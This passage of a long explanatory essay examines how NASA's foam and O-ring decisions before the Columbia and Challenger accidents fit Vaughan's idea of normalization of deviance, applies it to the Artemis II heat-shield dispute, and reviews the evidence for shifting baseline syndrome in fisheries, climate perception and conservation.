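- On 17 January Bob Page, who led the photo analysts, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager.
- On 21 January a United Space Alliance manager asked Lambert Austin, who ran NASA's shuttle integration office.
- The same day Rodney Rocha, the team's NASA co-chair, emailed his engineering managers. "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" he wrote.

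Hale and Austin each contacted the Defense Department, which began to prepare. On the morning of 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. They said no, and she never asked the Debris Assessment Team. NASA cancelled the request about 90 minutes after making it. According to one person's notes, Ham said that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it".

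The engineers then learned that they would have to show a "mandatory need" for pictures. They did not know what would count as one, and they needed the pictures to find out how serious the damage was. On 24 January they told Don McCormack, the manager who reported to Ham's team, that their analysis showed no safety-of-flight issue but was full of uncertainties. McCormack gave Ham's team a short verbal summary. When Ham asked whether it was "a turnaround issue only", he answered, "Right." By then a flight director had already told the crew that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

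Ham had doubts about the precedent. On 21 January she wrote to Dittemore that the rationale for flying after STS-112 "was lousy then and still is". But the Board concluded that she was mostly thinking about the next mission, which NASA would have to delay if that rationale failed.

Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*, a list of the Board's numbered conclusions, reports that foam in later impact tests caused damage to wing panels ranging from cracks to a hole 16 by 17 inches. The list also casts doubt on Ham's view that nothing could have helped, because NASA might have been able to send Atlantis to rescue the crew if it had confirmed severe damage before the seventh day of the flight. Page asked for pictures early enough to meet that deadline, but the two requests on 21 January, the sixth day, probably came too late.

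### Did the two accidents have the same history?

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board argues that the decisions about foam before Columbia and O-rings before Challenger followed "identical trajectories". In both cases, engineers saw something the design prohibited and concluded that the shuttle could tolerate it, and NASA kept flying. That decision became a precedent, so people took later damage as evidence that the design was behaving as predicted. The Board compares NASA's experience base to an "elastic waistband" that expanded to hold larger deviations.

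The Board's most convincing parallel is that both histories ended with engineers trying to prove that a shuttle was unsafe. They lacked the data to do so, partly because NASA had already decided the problem was minor and had not paid for the tests.

However, "identical" is too strong. The Board took its framework from Vaughan's book on Challenger, so the fact that it found the same pattern in Columbia is not fully independent support for that framework. Several details also fit the pattern poorly.

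O-ring damage got worse over time, but foam loss did not. The Board's history describes shedding as roughly constant over the shuttle's lifetime. Its comparison chapter calls the STS-112 strike the biggest foam hit to date, yet the ramp had lost wider pieces in 1983 and 1992. The range of foam loss that NASA accepted widened early and then stayed about the same until Columbia's last launch.

The starting points were different too. Engineers had expected no O-ring damage at all. The tile specification allowed almost no impact, but NASA was already planning for routine tile replacements before the first flight. The Board acknowledges this, and calls treating foam damage as more of the same maintenance "a small and logical next step". It also found no series of increasingly worried memos like the one the booster engineers had left.

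NASA downgraded the foam loss on STS-112 before the Columbia accident, as the Board says. The Board says the same about the O-ring problem before Challenger, but the joint's official rating had become more serious in 1982, even though some documents kept the old one. NASA's handling of foam also involved more rule-breaking than Vaughan found in the O-ring decisions. The Board concluded that NASA had not followed its own requirements on foam, and Ham's team met only five times in 16 days when the rules called for daily meetings.

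### Seventeen years later

After Challenger, NASA moved control of the shuttle program to headquarters and created a new safety office there. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that later managers had undone many of these reforms. In the decade before Columbia's loss, the shuttle budget lost 40 percent of its purchasing power. NASA cut staff and handed more work, including some safety oversight, to contractors. The shuttle flew 87 missions between the two accidents, which made the system look sound.

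The contractors were also losing experience. Boeing was moving responsibility for Crater from California to Houston. In October 2002, the shuttle program predicted that Boeing's moves would raise the risk to missions through the end of 2003. Columbia's last flight was the first the Houston engineers handled alone. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before, and nobody asked the California experts for help.

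Written records did not make up for this. NASA had a database of lessons learned, but engineers consulted it only occasionally. Another database tracked technical problems, but included foam strikes only if managers had declared them In-Flight Anomalies. Classifying the STS-112 foam strike as an "action" therefore also kept it out of that database, where someone looking for a trend might have found it. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 items whose failure could destroy an orbiter, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review.

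The best evidence that NASA forgot a lesson comes from STS-27R in December 1988, the second flight after Challenger. Debris, probably from the nose of a booster, hit Atlantis during launch. The next day Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. Atlantis landed with 707 dents and a missing tile, and its commander believed a thick aluminum plate under the gap may have prevented a burn-through. Investigators recommended better records and design changes to eliminate debris. Columbia had no robotic arm on its last flight, but managers turned down the chance to have someone else inspect the shuttle. The Board blamed a lack of institutional memory.

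Some people remembered the older practices and requirements. Rocha's email mentioned "old timers" who recalled getting outside pictures of missing tiles in the early 1980s. On 22 January Ham asked whether NASA could say that foam was too light to endanger the orbiter. Austin replied "NO", cited the original no-debris requirement, and explained that reviewers had never been able to rule out a catastrophe. His answer reached her hours after the request for pictures was cancelled, and NASA still took none.

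NASA kept the debris rule on paper for more than twenty years, and its staff could still cite it, but they reinterpreted it by judging each flight against earlier flights. The managers in charge had also partly forgotten the lesson of STS-27R, which was to inspect the orbiter after a serious strike. Engineers still wanted to inspect Columbia, but their reasons never properly reached Ham. That failure is closer to what Vaughan calls structural secrecy than to forgetting.

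## Does normalization of deviance explain accidents, or only describe them afterwards?

Most rival explanations of the Challenger accident accept Vaughan's chronology. Engineers found burn damage on the O-rings, NASA kept flying, and the night before the launch Thiokol's engineers argued against it and lost. The rival explanations differ from Vaughan's on why this happened. If managers simply overruled people who knew better, we can learn little from the accident about how standards drift.

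### Pressure, power and groupthink

The Presidential Commission blamed the managers. It concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its recommendation at Marshall's urging, and against its own engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Boisjoly also blamed them, as did Allan McDonald, Thiokol's most senior representative at the launch site, who kept opposing the launch after his company had stopped doing so. According to *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an account by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, McDonald brought the teleconference to the Commission's attention. He later said that some NASA and Thiokol staff had been untruthful in the months after the accident. Others suspected that Thiokol's managers were worried about their bid for a new booster contract.

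Thiokol's reversal is hard to explain without some pressure of this kind, because nobody ran a new test during the half-hour break.

Vaughan replies that both engineers and managers believed the joint was safe to fly. Aerossurance adds that nobody ever proved that NASA headquarters or the White House had pressed for the launch. McDonald's evidence about the aftermath doesn't settle much either, since people have reasons to hide honest mistakes too.

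The sociologist Charles Perrow raised a different objection in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, his book on disasters in complex technology. He argued that in the Challenger case, managers used their power over engineers directly, and that talk of culture obscures this. Vaughan's account does include power, but its influence is mostly indirect, through budgets and schedules that shape what engineers find normal.

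Perrow's better-known theory, about "normal accidents", fits Challenger badly, and he did not count Challenger as one. A normal accident happens when several failures interact in a way nobody foresaw, in a system so complex and tightly linked that such accidents are unavoidable. Challenger broke up because one joint failed, and engineers had been writing memos about that joint since 1977.

Another explanation is groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for members of a close-knit group suppressing their doubts to preserve agreement. Thiokol's private discussion looks a little like this, because the managers settled the matter among themselves. The teleconference as a whole does not, because its 34 participants, at three sites, argued openly. Groupthink on one evening also can't explain four years of reviews by different panels.

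Perrow's view seems right about the night before the Challenger launch. It explains the earlier flights less well. By Vaughan's account, Boisjoly himself considered the boosters an acceptable risk at that time, so no manager had to overrule him.

### Bad statistics

Richard Feynman blamed the failure on faulty reasoning. In his appendix to the Commission's report, he attacked a claim that the O-rings had a safety factor of three because one had burned only a third of the way through. He compared this to a bridge beam designed to carry a load without cracking. If the beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, there is no safety factor, because the design has already failed. Feynman also found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

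Three statisticians, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), later carried out the analysis that Thiokol had lacked. In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, they used the 23 earlier flights with O-ring records, including the undamaged ones, to relate the probability of damage ($p$) to the joint temperature ($t$):

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bt$$

They chose $a$ and $b$ to fit the flight record, then estimated how often a damaged joint would go on to fail completely. At 31°F, the temperature of Challenger's launch, they put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at at least 13 percent. Waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have cut it to about 2 percent.

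The 13 percent estimate is rough because the coldest earlier flight was 22 degrees warmer. The 2 percent estimate rests on firmer data. If every launch carried a 2 percent risk, 24 launches in a row would succeed about 62 percent of the time ($0.98^{24} \approx 0.62$). Even at a risk of 10 percent, they would all succeed about 8 percent of the time. NASA's managers treated 24 safe launches as strong evidence that the seals were safe, but a dangerous joint could easily have produced the same record.

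Aerossurance notes that the statistician Edward Tufte thought a better chart would have stopped the launch, but that it is unclear how much of the data anyone had collected in one place. Thiokol's engineers faxed NASA the same data they had previously used to support launching. Vaughan's account helps to explain the bad statistics. Reviewers had spent years asking whether each new burn resembled the last one, so nobody had a reason to plot the flights with no burns.

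### Does a lucky escape make people bolder?

One step in Vaughan's account is simple enough to test in an experiment. She says that safe returns made NASA more confident in the joint. If she is right, people should become less careful after a near miss, an event that could have ended in disaster but did not.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) first asked participants, including students and NASA employees and contractors, to rate the manager of an unmanned space mission. In one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third it escaped failure only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both above the manager whose mission failed.

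In a second set of experiments, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that could wreck it. Screenshots that Dillon and Tinsley published show that the near-miss group read an extra paragraph about near misses. That group was more likely than the comparison group to choose the riskier option.

Dillon and Tinsley considered whether participants became bolder because they were learning from the safe outcome, which is some evidence of safety. They concluded that participants had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the odds, but felt safer about the same odds. Feeling safer without new grounds is much closer to what Vaughan describes than sensible learning would be.

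The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios about hurricanes and deepwater drilling. People took fewer precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but more when they saw it as one that almost did. Near misses don't always make people complacent in real evacuations either. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996. Researchers looked for a "cry wolf" effect when Hurricane Fran approached later that year and did not find one.

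Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found a similar split in US airlines' records from 1990 to 2007. The airlines became safer after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without a clear warning. NASA's reaction to the O-rings partly fits this pattern. It imposed no launch constraint after the milder burns, but did after a secondary seal burned in 1985, though Mulloy kept waiving the constraint.

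These findings support one step in Vaughan's account. The experiments show individuals becoming more willing to take risks with a hypothetical mission, whereas she describes organizations rewriting their standards over several years. NASA's records offer some evidence on that longer process. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) cites a count showing that the number of anomalies reported on shuttle missions fell over time before both accidents. The researchers who made the count thought staff had stopped reporting familiar problems rather than fixed them. The history of the foam makes this plausible, but some of the decline could also have come from real repairs as the shuttle matured.

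### What 33 studies add

Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021 for research on normalization of deviance in dangerous industries. They found 147 separate publications and kept 33, of which 14 concerned healthcare. They excluded papers that discussed only the shuttle accidents, so their review is a fair source of evidence beyond NASA. The table groups the studies by the type of evidence the reviewers listed for each.

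| Type of evidence | Studies |
|---|---|
| Conceptual argument | 13 |
| Case studies, mostly of accidents or other failures | 7 |
| Interviews, observation or focus groups | 5 |
| Analysis of incident reports, policies or malpractice claims | 4 |
| Reviews of earlier publications or cases | 4 |

Only five studies involved talking to or watching people at work, and those that reported a sample size had fewer than 30 participants each. None tested in a controlled experiment whether a run of safe outcomes makes deviations more likely. Sedlar and colleagues acknowledge that primary data were "severely limited" and that their own model of the process is untested. One person coded all the texts. The reviewers did not grade the studies' quality because the usual tools don't apply to conceptual papers.

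Many of the papers also describe something different from what Vaughan found. The reviewers define normalization of deviance as the acceptance of "deviant practices", and their examples include clinicians who disconnect monitors before a patient is fully awake and firefighters who skip safety checks. These people are breaking procedures, whereas NASA's engineers followed theirs. The reviewers treat growing comfort with risk as integral to the process, but they found it in only three of the 14 healthcare papers, compared with eight of the nine on energy and process industries. The term may now cover two processes. Workers who take shortcuts to save time know they are breaking the rules, even if they stop worrying about it.

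### The accidents that did not happen

Researchers usually choose their cases because something went wrong, which can mislead them about causes. Suppose 800 out of 1,000 factories tolerate a slowly worsening fault, the other 200 don't, and 1 percent of each group has a serious accident. Researchers who studied the ten accidents would find a tolerated fault behind eight of them. Tolerating the fault would look like a powerful cause of disaster, even though it made no difference to the accident rate. To find that out, they would also need to study the 990 factories that had no serious accident.

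Many tolerated deviations never lead to an accident. NASA flew with thousands of waivers for critical parts, yet it lost an orbiter on only two of the shuttle's first 113 flights. A waiver doesn't prove drift, but the number of waivers gives some idea of how many known weaknesses an organization can operate with. According to one of the oil and gas papers that Sedlar and colleagues reviewed, workers' shortcuts rarely lead to serious process accidents. If so, a manager who sees staff tolerating a deviation learns very little about whether a disaster is coming.

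Hindsight adds to the difficulty. Vaughan criticized the Commission for it, arguing that outsiders saw the O-ring damage as a strong warning because they knew the outcome, while insiders saw each burn as one event in a long stream of decisions. She tried to avoid the error by reconstructing those decisions in order, using 122,000 pages of NASA material, 160 interviews conducted for the Commission, and her own interviews. But she already knew which part had failed, and nobody has written a comparable history of the shuttle's other "acceptable risk" parts that held.

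This weakness affects some of her claims more than others. The documents show fairly directly that reviewers used each accepted burn to justify the next, and that would be true even if Challenger had landed safely. So normalization of deviance does explain how careful people came to approve damage they would once have rejected. But we would need the missing comparison to show that organizations that drift like this have more accidents than those that don't.

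A prediction made before an accident would be better evidence. Vaughan came close to making one in 1996, seven years before Columbia broke up, when she warned about NASA's budget. But she identified the conditions for an accident without saying what might fail or when, and budget pressure was common at NASA.

### Orion's heat shield

The dispute over Artemis II, the first crewed flight of NASA's Orion capsule, gave critics a chance to apply the idea before the outcome was known. An uncrewed Orion had returned from the Moon in December 2022, on the Artemis I mission, with unexpected damage to its heat shield. The shield is made of blocks of Avcoat, a material that is supposed to char and wear away gradually as it absorbs heat. NASA's inspector general reported that the shield had worn away differently than expected in more than 100 places, and listed this among the anomalies that posed "significant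 risks" to a crew (NASA OIG, 2024).

NASA's investigators concluded that gas had built up inside the Avcoat, because it was not permeable enough to let the gas escape, and had cracked the charred layer. They blamed the capsule's "skip" re-entry, in which it dips into the atmosphere, rises and then descends again. NASA decided to keep the shield already fitted to the Artemis II capsule and change the re-entry path. It also moved the flight to April 2026, partly to allow for work on the life-support systems.

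Charles Camarda, a heat-shield specialist and former astronaut, thought this was a grave mistake. After attending a meeting at NASA headquarters on 8 January 2026, he set out his case in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (Camarda, 2026), which cites Vaughan's book and compares the decision at length with Challenger and Columbia. He made several arguments:

- NASA's tool for predicting cracks relied on flat samples 4 to 6 inches across, and could not predict when pieces would break off a curved shield 16.5 feet wide.
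- Engineers had seen pieces break off in a laboratory test in 2019 and had dismissed the result.
- The new shield was even less permeable than the old one.
- About 40 to 45 percent of the medium and large pieces lost on Artemis I had come off in the first burst of heating, so changing the path "would do little" to prevent a repeat.

Others drew the connection more loosely. The Space Review's *Normalization of deviance* opened with a photograph of the Artemis I heat shield. Fortune (2026) quoted Camarda's warning that NASA was "playing Russian roulette", the same image Feynman had used for the O-rings. Another critic told Scientific American that the mission would probably succeed, but put the risk of a heat-shield failure between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50.

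NASA's defenders said the agency had done the opposite of drifting. Paul Hill led an independent review of the investigation, and in *After critics decry Orion heat shield decision, NASA reviewer says agency is correct* he praised the depth of NASA's testing. He said two people on his team had at first opposed flying the shield as built, but the team agreed unanimously on every conclusion. Camarda saw this unanimity as a bad sign. He wrote that the team's leader had ruled out dissenting opinions early, and that one member who had said he would not fly on Artemis II later changed his mind. An observer can't tell from the vote alone whether good evidence or social pressure persuaded the objectors.

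Mission managers were also unanimous in approving the launch, KQ2 reported. Orion carried four astronauts around the Moon and splashed down safely on 10 April 2026. In October, NASA (2026) announced that further analysis had confirmed the heat shield performed as expected. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) reports that the analysis found nine spots of char loss, compared with 103 on Artemis I. Engineers were still testing samples of the shield at the time.

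The safe landing is only weak evidence that the decision was sound. A shield with a 1 in 5 chance of failing survives 80 percent of the time. Someone who thought before the flight that the risk was equally likely to be 1 in 5 or 1 in 50 should still have given 1 in 5 a 45 percent chance after the landing. Treating the landing as proof would repeat the reasoning that Vaughan criticized.

The count of damaged spots is much better evidence, because NASA and Camarda had predicted different results. Howard Hu, who managed the Orion program, told National Geographic before the flight to expect some char loss, though less than on Artemis I. Camarda had expected the new path to make little difference, but NASA's prediction was correct.

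His criticism of NASA's culture is harder to judge, partly because the case never matched Vaughan's pattern very well. The O-ring standard widened over a series of flights, but Orion had flown only once with this type of shield. NASA treated the damage as a serious anomaly, spent about two years investigating it and changed how the capsule would fly. Camarda's complaints about restricted information and overconfident models could all be true without any standard having drifted. If the capsule had burned up, though, many people would have called it another case of normalization of deviance and described the 2019 test as the first ignored warning.

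How NASA treats the nine remaining spots is a better test of drift than the landing was. If reviewers start to treat that level of damage as normal and later approve 15 spots because 15 is close to nine, they will repeat the O-ring cycle, whether or not anyone gets hurt. So far NASA has instead changed the shield for Artemis III to make the permeability of the Avcoat blocks more consistent, even though the crew returned safely with the old design.

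## What is shifting baseline syndrome, and how good is the evidence for it?

Pauly's 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, is one page long. Researchers have since looked for the syndrome in people's views of forests, birds, rivers and the weather. They have often found that older people describe a richer past than younger people do, but have rarely been able to show why.

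### Pauly's argument

Pauly, himself a fisheries scientist, argued that people in his field take the fish stocks they find at the start of their careers as a baseline and measure later changes against it. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk, and the new scientists take the smaller stocks as their baseline. If a stock halves during each of three successive careers, the third scientist retires having seen half the fish disappear, although only an eighth of the original stock is left.

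Pauly thought this would lead scientists to underestimate what overfishing had cost, and to set their targets for recovery too low.

Pauly's remedy was to take old anecdotes seriously. Astronomers use ancient records of comets and exploding stars, and oceanographers use old temperature readings from ships, but fisheries scientists had no comparable way of using early accounts of fish. One of his examples was a colleague's grandfather, who fished for mackerel between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s. Bluefin tuna kept getting tangled in his nets, which annoyed him because nobody would buy them. By 1995 bluefin had disappeared from most of the region. Pauly considered the grandfather's story as factual as a temperature record, and wanted scientists to develop ways to include such reports in their models. In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*,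 he complains that many fisheries scientists still dismiss information about the past as anecdotal.

The essay itself contained no test of whether scientists' baselines really shift.

### Two kinds of amnesia

*Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (Papworth, Rist and colleagues, 2009) divides the syndrome into two forms. In generational amnesia, younger people never learn of earlier conditions. In personal amnesia, people forget conditions they lived through and come to believe things were always much as they are now.

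Papworth and colleagues also set two conditions for showing that the syndrome is present. The environment must have changed, and people's perceptions must match what the account predicts. Under generational amnesia, older people should know about the change and younger people should not. Under personal amnesia, even people who lived through the change should describe the past as being like the present.

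The first condition matters because people can remember a change that never happened, which psychologists call a memory illusion. An old angler who says the fish used to be bigger might be right or just nostalgic. To find out, someone has to check the claim against records from the time.

### Photographs and fishers

Key West, Florida, has unusually good records of this kind. After each trip, crews on the large charter boats hung the biggest fish on a display board, and for decades the same photographer took pictures of them. For *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, McClenachan (2009) used the height of the boards as a scale to measure 865 fish in photographs from 1956 to 1985 and 410 in pictures she took in 2007. The average trophy fish weighed 19.9 kg in the late 1950s and 2.3 kg in 2007. Large groupers made up two-thirds of the early catch by weight, but by 2007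 most of the fish on the boards were small snappers. Bans on catching two of the biggest groupers explain part of the decline in size, but the decline remained when McClenachan left out the protected species.

The price of a fishing trip did not fall as the fish got smaller. Customers may have come to see small fish as normal, but McClenachan did not ask them, and some people will pay the same for a day at sea whatever they catch. Her photographs are excellent evidence that the fish changed, which is the first of Papworth and colleagues' conditions, but they cannot show what anyone remembered.

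To test whether people's baselines have shifted, researchers have to talk to them. The first quantitative test, in 2005, was a survey of 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years. Compared with the young fishers, the old ones named five times as many species and four times as many fishing sites that they said were once plentiful but now depleted. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realized that large species had ever been common, even though older people in the area could still remember it.

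The comparison of best days is weaker evidence than it looks, because older fishers have had more days to choose from. If an exceptional catch comes once in 20 years on average, a fisher has a 92 percent chance of getting at least one in a 50-year career, but only a 23 percent chance in a five-year career. Longer careers would therefore produce some gap even if fish stocks had never changed, though they probably can't explain a 25-fold gap. The finding about large species is stronger evidence, because it concerns what young fishers knew about the time before they started fishing.

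Other surveys of fishers have found similar differences. *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* reports that older fishers there described a larger decline since 1970 than younger ones. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* (2014) reports that in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, 73 percent of the older fishers who haul nets in from the beach considered one shark species overexploited. Beginners thought the shark was naturally rare, a belief that gives them no reason to want fewer boats.

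### How far back do people look?

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, estimated people's baselines from Twitter posts instead of surveys. They collected 2.18 billion posts from the continental United States, dated between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many mentioned the weather in each county each week. They compared each week's temperature with the county's 1981–1990 average for the same week, then tested whether an unusual temperature drew less comment in places that had had similar temperatures in several recent years.

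In cold weather, a week about 3°C colder than the 1980s average drew extra comment at first, but after about five years of such weeks people stopped remarking on them. Unusual heat in humid places seemed to lose its novelty even faster, though that estimate is less precise. The overall pattern implied that people judge temperature against the weather of two to eight years ago, giving the most weight to the most recent of those years.

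To test whether people had stopped commenting because the weather no longer bothered them, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made people's posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure. Users had apparently stopped being surprised by the weather but had not become more comfortable in it.

A baseline that follows the weather so closely can hide a large change. If summers warm by 0.05°C a year and people compare each one with the weather of five years earlier, every summer will seem only 0.25°C warmer than normal, even after a century has added 5°C. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to climate projections for a century of high emissions and found that the average temperature would feel cooler than normal in about a quarter of years.

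Few people in a county are replaced by a new generation within five years, so this result is closer to personal amnesia than generational amnesia. But a Twitter user who stops posting about hot Julys may still remember that Julys used to be cooler. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* adds that the study does not show whether the loss of novelty affects people's beliefs about climate change, which also depend on things like their politics.

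Chinese historical records suggest a longer memory, of roughly 20 to 40 years. In *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia*, Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) used written accounts of droughts and floods around the Yellow River from 1470 to 1900 to sort years into five grades, from severely wet to severely dry. They compared these grades with tree-ring estimates of how wet each year was. The two series agreed only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement. Song and colleagues then recalculated the tree-ring series to measure each year against a moving window of years instead of the whole four centuries. The match was generally best with windows of 20 to 40 years, as one would expect if the people writing the records judged each drought against those they had lived through.

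Song and colleagues also simulated record-keepers with limited lifespans. When the record-keepers relied on their own experience, the match peaked at a window of about one generation, as it had in the real data. There was no such peak when they relied on a shared archive.

However, the moving window raised the correlation only slightly over the whole period, by at most about 5 percent, from 0.19 to 0.20. The gain was larger within separate 200-year stretches, where it reached about 20 percent. A moving window would also remove any slow error in the tree-ring estimates, which could improve the match even if no one had forgotten anything. This is plausible because the tree-ring series had a correlation of only 0.35 with measured rainfall in the twentieth century.

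The two studies give very different answers, a few years and a few decades, but they measured different things. People can stop finding cold weeks worth posting about long before chroniclers forget the last great drought, so people may not have a single baseline for the weather.

### Counting the studies

In *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, Soga and Gaston (2024) searched for every quantitative study comparing the environmental baselines of people with different ages or lengths of experience. They found 73 studies from 30 countries, containing 77 measures of perception. For each measure, they recorded which group had the higher baseline, which usually meant the group that saw more deterioration.

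| Subject | Measures | Older people had higher baselines | Younger people had higher baselines | Unclear or conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 42 | 24 | 7 | 11 |
| Depletion of natural resources, mainly fish | 23 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Environmental degradation | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Biodiversity loss | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 77 | 55 | 9 | 13 |

Older people had the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 clear cases (85.9 percent), and in 71 percent of all cases when the unclear ones are included. If age made no difference, chance would almost never produce such an uneven split among the clear cases. The pattern appeared in both rich and poor countries.

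This method is called vote counting because each measure gets one vote, regardless of how many people were surveyed, how large the difference was, or whether it was statistically significant. In one Italian study, the youngest fishers named over 80 percent fewer seabed species as depleted than the oldest did, while some other studies found almost no difference between age groups. Soga and Gaston could not calculate an average effect because the studies were too different and many gave too few details. Their count is good evidence that the age difference is common, but it does not show how large the difference usually is.

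The studies were not especially strong either. Soga and Gaston gave them an average quality score of 2.0 out of 5. Fewer than one in six justified their sample size, and none compared the people who responded with those who did not. Only about half accounted for any other factor, such as gender, that might explain the results.

Fisheries researchers often set out to find an age difference, and Soga and Gaston suspect that some who found none didn't publish. That could help explain the high count for natural resources, 22 out of 23, but so could the particularly severe decline in fish stocks.

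About 80 percent of the measures came from fishers, farmers and others who make their living directly from the land or sea. Far fewer came from scientists or policymakers, so the review tests the syndrome in general much better than it tests Pauly's claim about his colleagues.

Hanazaki, Herbst and colleagues (2013) used a less strict test in an earlier review, *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research*. They looked at 84 studies of what people of different ages know about useful plants, and found some evidence of the syndrome in 54 percent. They counted a study as evidence if younger people knew less and the study also mentioned, often only anecdotally, that plants were becoming scarcer. They pointed out that older people may know more about plants simply because they have had longer to learn.

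### Why age comparisons can mislead

Adding more studies of the same kind would not solve this problem. All of the studies that Soga and Gaston reviewed compared people of different ages at a single point in time. Suppose a 70-year-old fisher says the fish have declined badly, and a 25-year-old sees little change. There are at least three possible reasons:

- **Lost knowledge:** Nobody ever told the younger fisher what the sea used to be like.
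- **Nostalgia:** The older fisher exaggerates how good the fishing was.
- **Experience:** The older fisher has had more time to learn about fish, or has watched a longer stretch of the decline.

The length of the decline matters because many studies ask people how much has changed during their own time. Suppose a stock falls steadily from 100 tonnes to 20 over 50 years. A fisher who worked through all 50 has seen it drop by 80 percent, while one who started five years ago has seen it drop from 28 tonnes to 20, or 29 percent. Both can report what they saw accurately, and the newer fisher may also know about the earlier decline. To test for generational amnesia, a researcher has to ask young people about the period before their own and check their answers.

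People can also judge the same facts differently. *Fishers' Perceptions of Fishing Dynamics and Socio-environmental Threats in Coastal Protected Areas* (2026) notes that different perceptions in Brazilian fishing communities do not necessarily mean different ecological knowledge.

Soga and Gaston think nostalgia is unlikely to have affected their results much, because almost all the studies took place where the environment was getting worse. This is a fair reason to doubt that older people imagined the decline, but they could still have exaggerated it. Most of the studies lacked the detailed historical data needed to check.

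A better study would interview the same people repeatedly over several decades. If their memories of the 1990s grew rosier as they aged, that would suggest nostalgia. If their memories drifted towards present conditions, that would suggest personal amnesia. If their memories held steady while each new group of young people started with a lower baseline, the cause would more likely be generational. Soga and Gaston found no studies of this type.

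### Checking memories against records

A few researchers have compared people's answers with real data. Jones, Turvey and colleagues asked members of the British public about long-term changes in ten bird species (*Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, 2020). Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020) reports that younger people were generally worse at recognizing how bird numbers had changed, but that knowledge and experience of nature could help close the gap.

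Jones, Turvey and Papworth (2021), in *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome*, put similar questions to people who manage British nature reserves and got a different result. The managers' experience had no significant effect on how many birds they thought there were now, how many there could be at most, or how many there should be. Jones and colleagues calculated that any effect a larger study might detect would be too small to matter much in practice. They concluded that the syndrome may be less of a threat to conservation management than researchers had assumed.

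This is only one profession in one country, but reserve managers are much closer than fishers or farmers to the experts Pauly had in mind. They may do better because they can look up old bird counts instead of relying on memory.

Even so, an organization can adopt a recent baseline without anyone on its staff forgetting anything. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* (2025) describes how, in 2012, a British government adviser used data from the previous ten years to set restoration goals for the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea. Historical records show that the area's wildlife had been declining since the early nineteenth century. In New Zealand, the absence of young snapper from certain nursery habitats puzzled people because they thought the habitats were healthy. *Overcoming Shifting Baselines* (2025) argues that the habitats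 had deteriorated before anyone collected thorough data on them.

Recent fieldwork in Brazil also failed to find the expected pattern. *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome* (da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) studied two rural communities, one beside a badly degraded forest and one beside a forest that a sugar company guards against fires and logging. The researchers asked 210 adults whether each of ten medicinal trees and shrubs had become more or less common since their childhood, or since they first came across it. They expected older people to report more change, especially near the degraded forest, but answers were fairly similar across age groups.

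Older residents may have passed on what they knew, which would protect younger people from generational amnesia. But long-term residents near the guarded forest said it had barely changed in decades, so there may have been little change to forget. The study covered only two communities, so it can't show that degraded forests have no effect, but it does show that younger people don't always hold lower baselines.

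### When nature recovers

Baselines could also shift upwards. If an environment improves, younger people may take the better conditions for granted while older people still compare them with the worst years. Only nine of Soga and Gaston's 77 measures showed younger people with higher baselines, and most of those differences were not statistically significant. But nearly all the studies took place where nature was declining, so they were unlikely to find many upward shifts. The British reserve managers showed signs of one for one of six bird species.

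The Chinese city of Harbin is a better test, because its environment got worse and then partly recovered. According to official records, the number of fish species in the city's stretch of the Songhua River fell from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then rose to 64 by 2020 after the city cleaned up the water and restocked the river. Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues surveyed 1,018 people about this history and about changes to water quality and green space in a new district beside the river (*Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, 2025).

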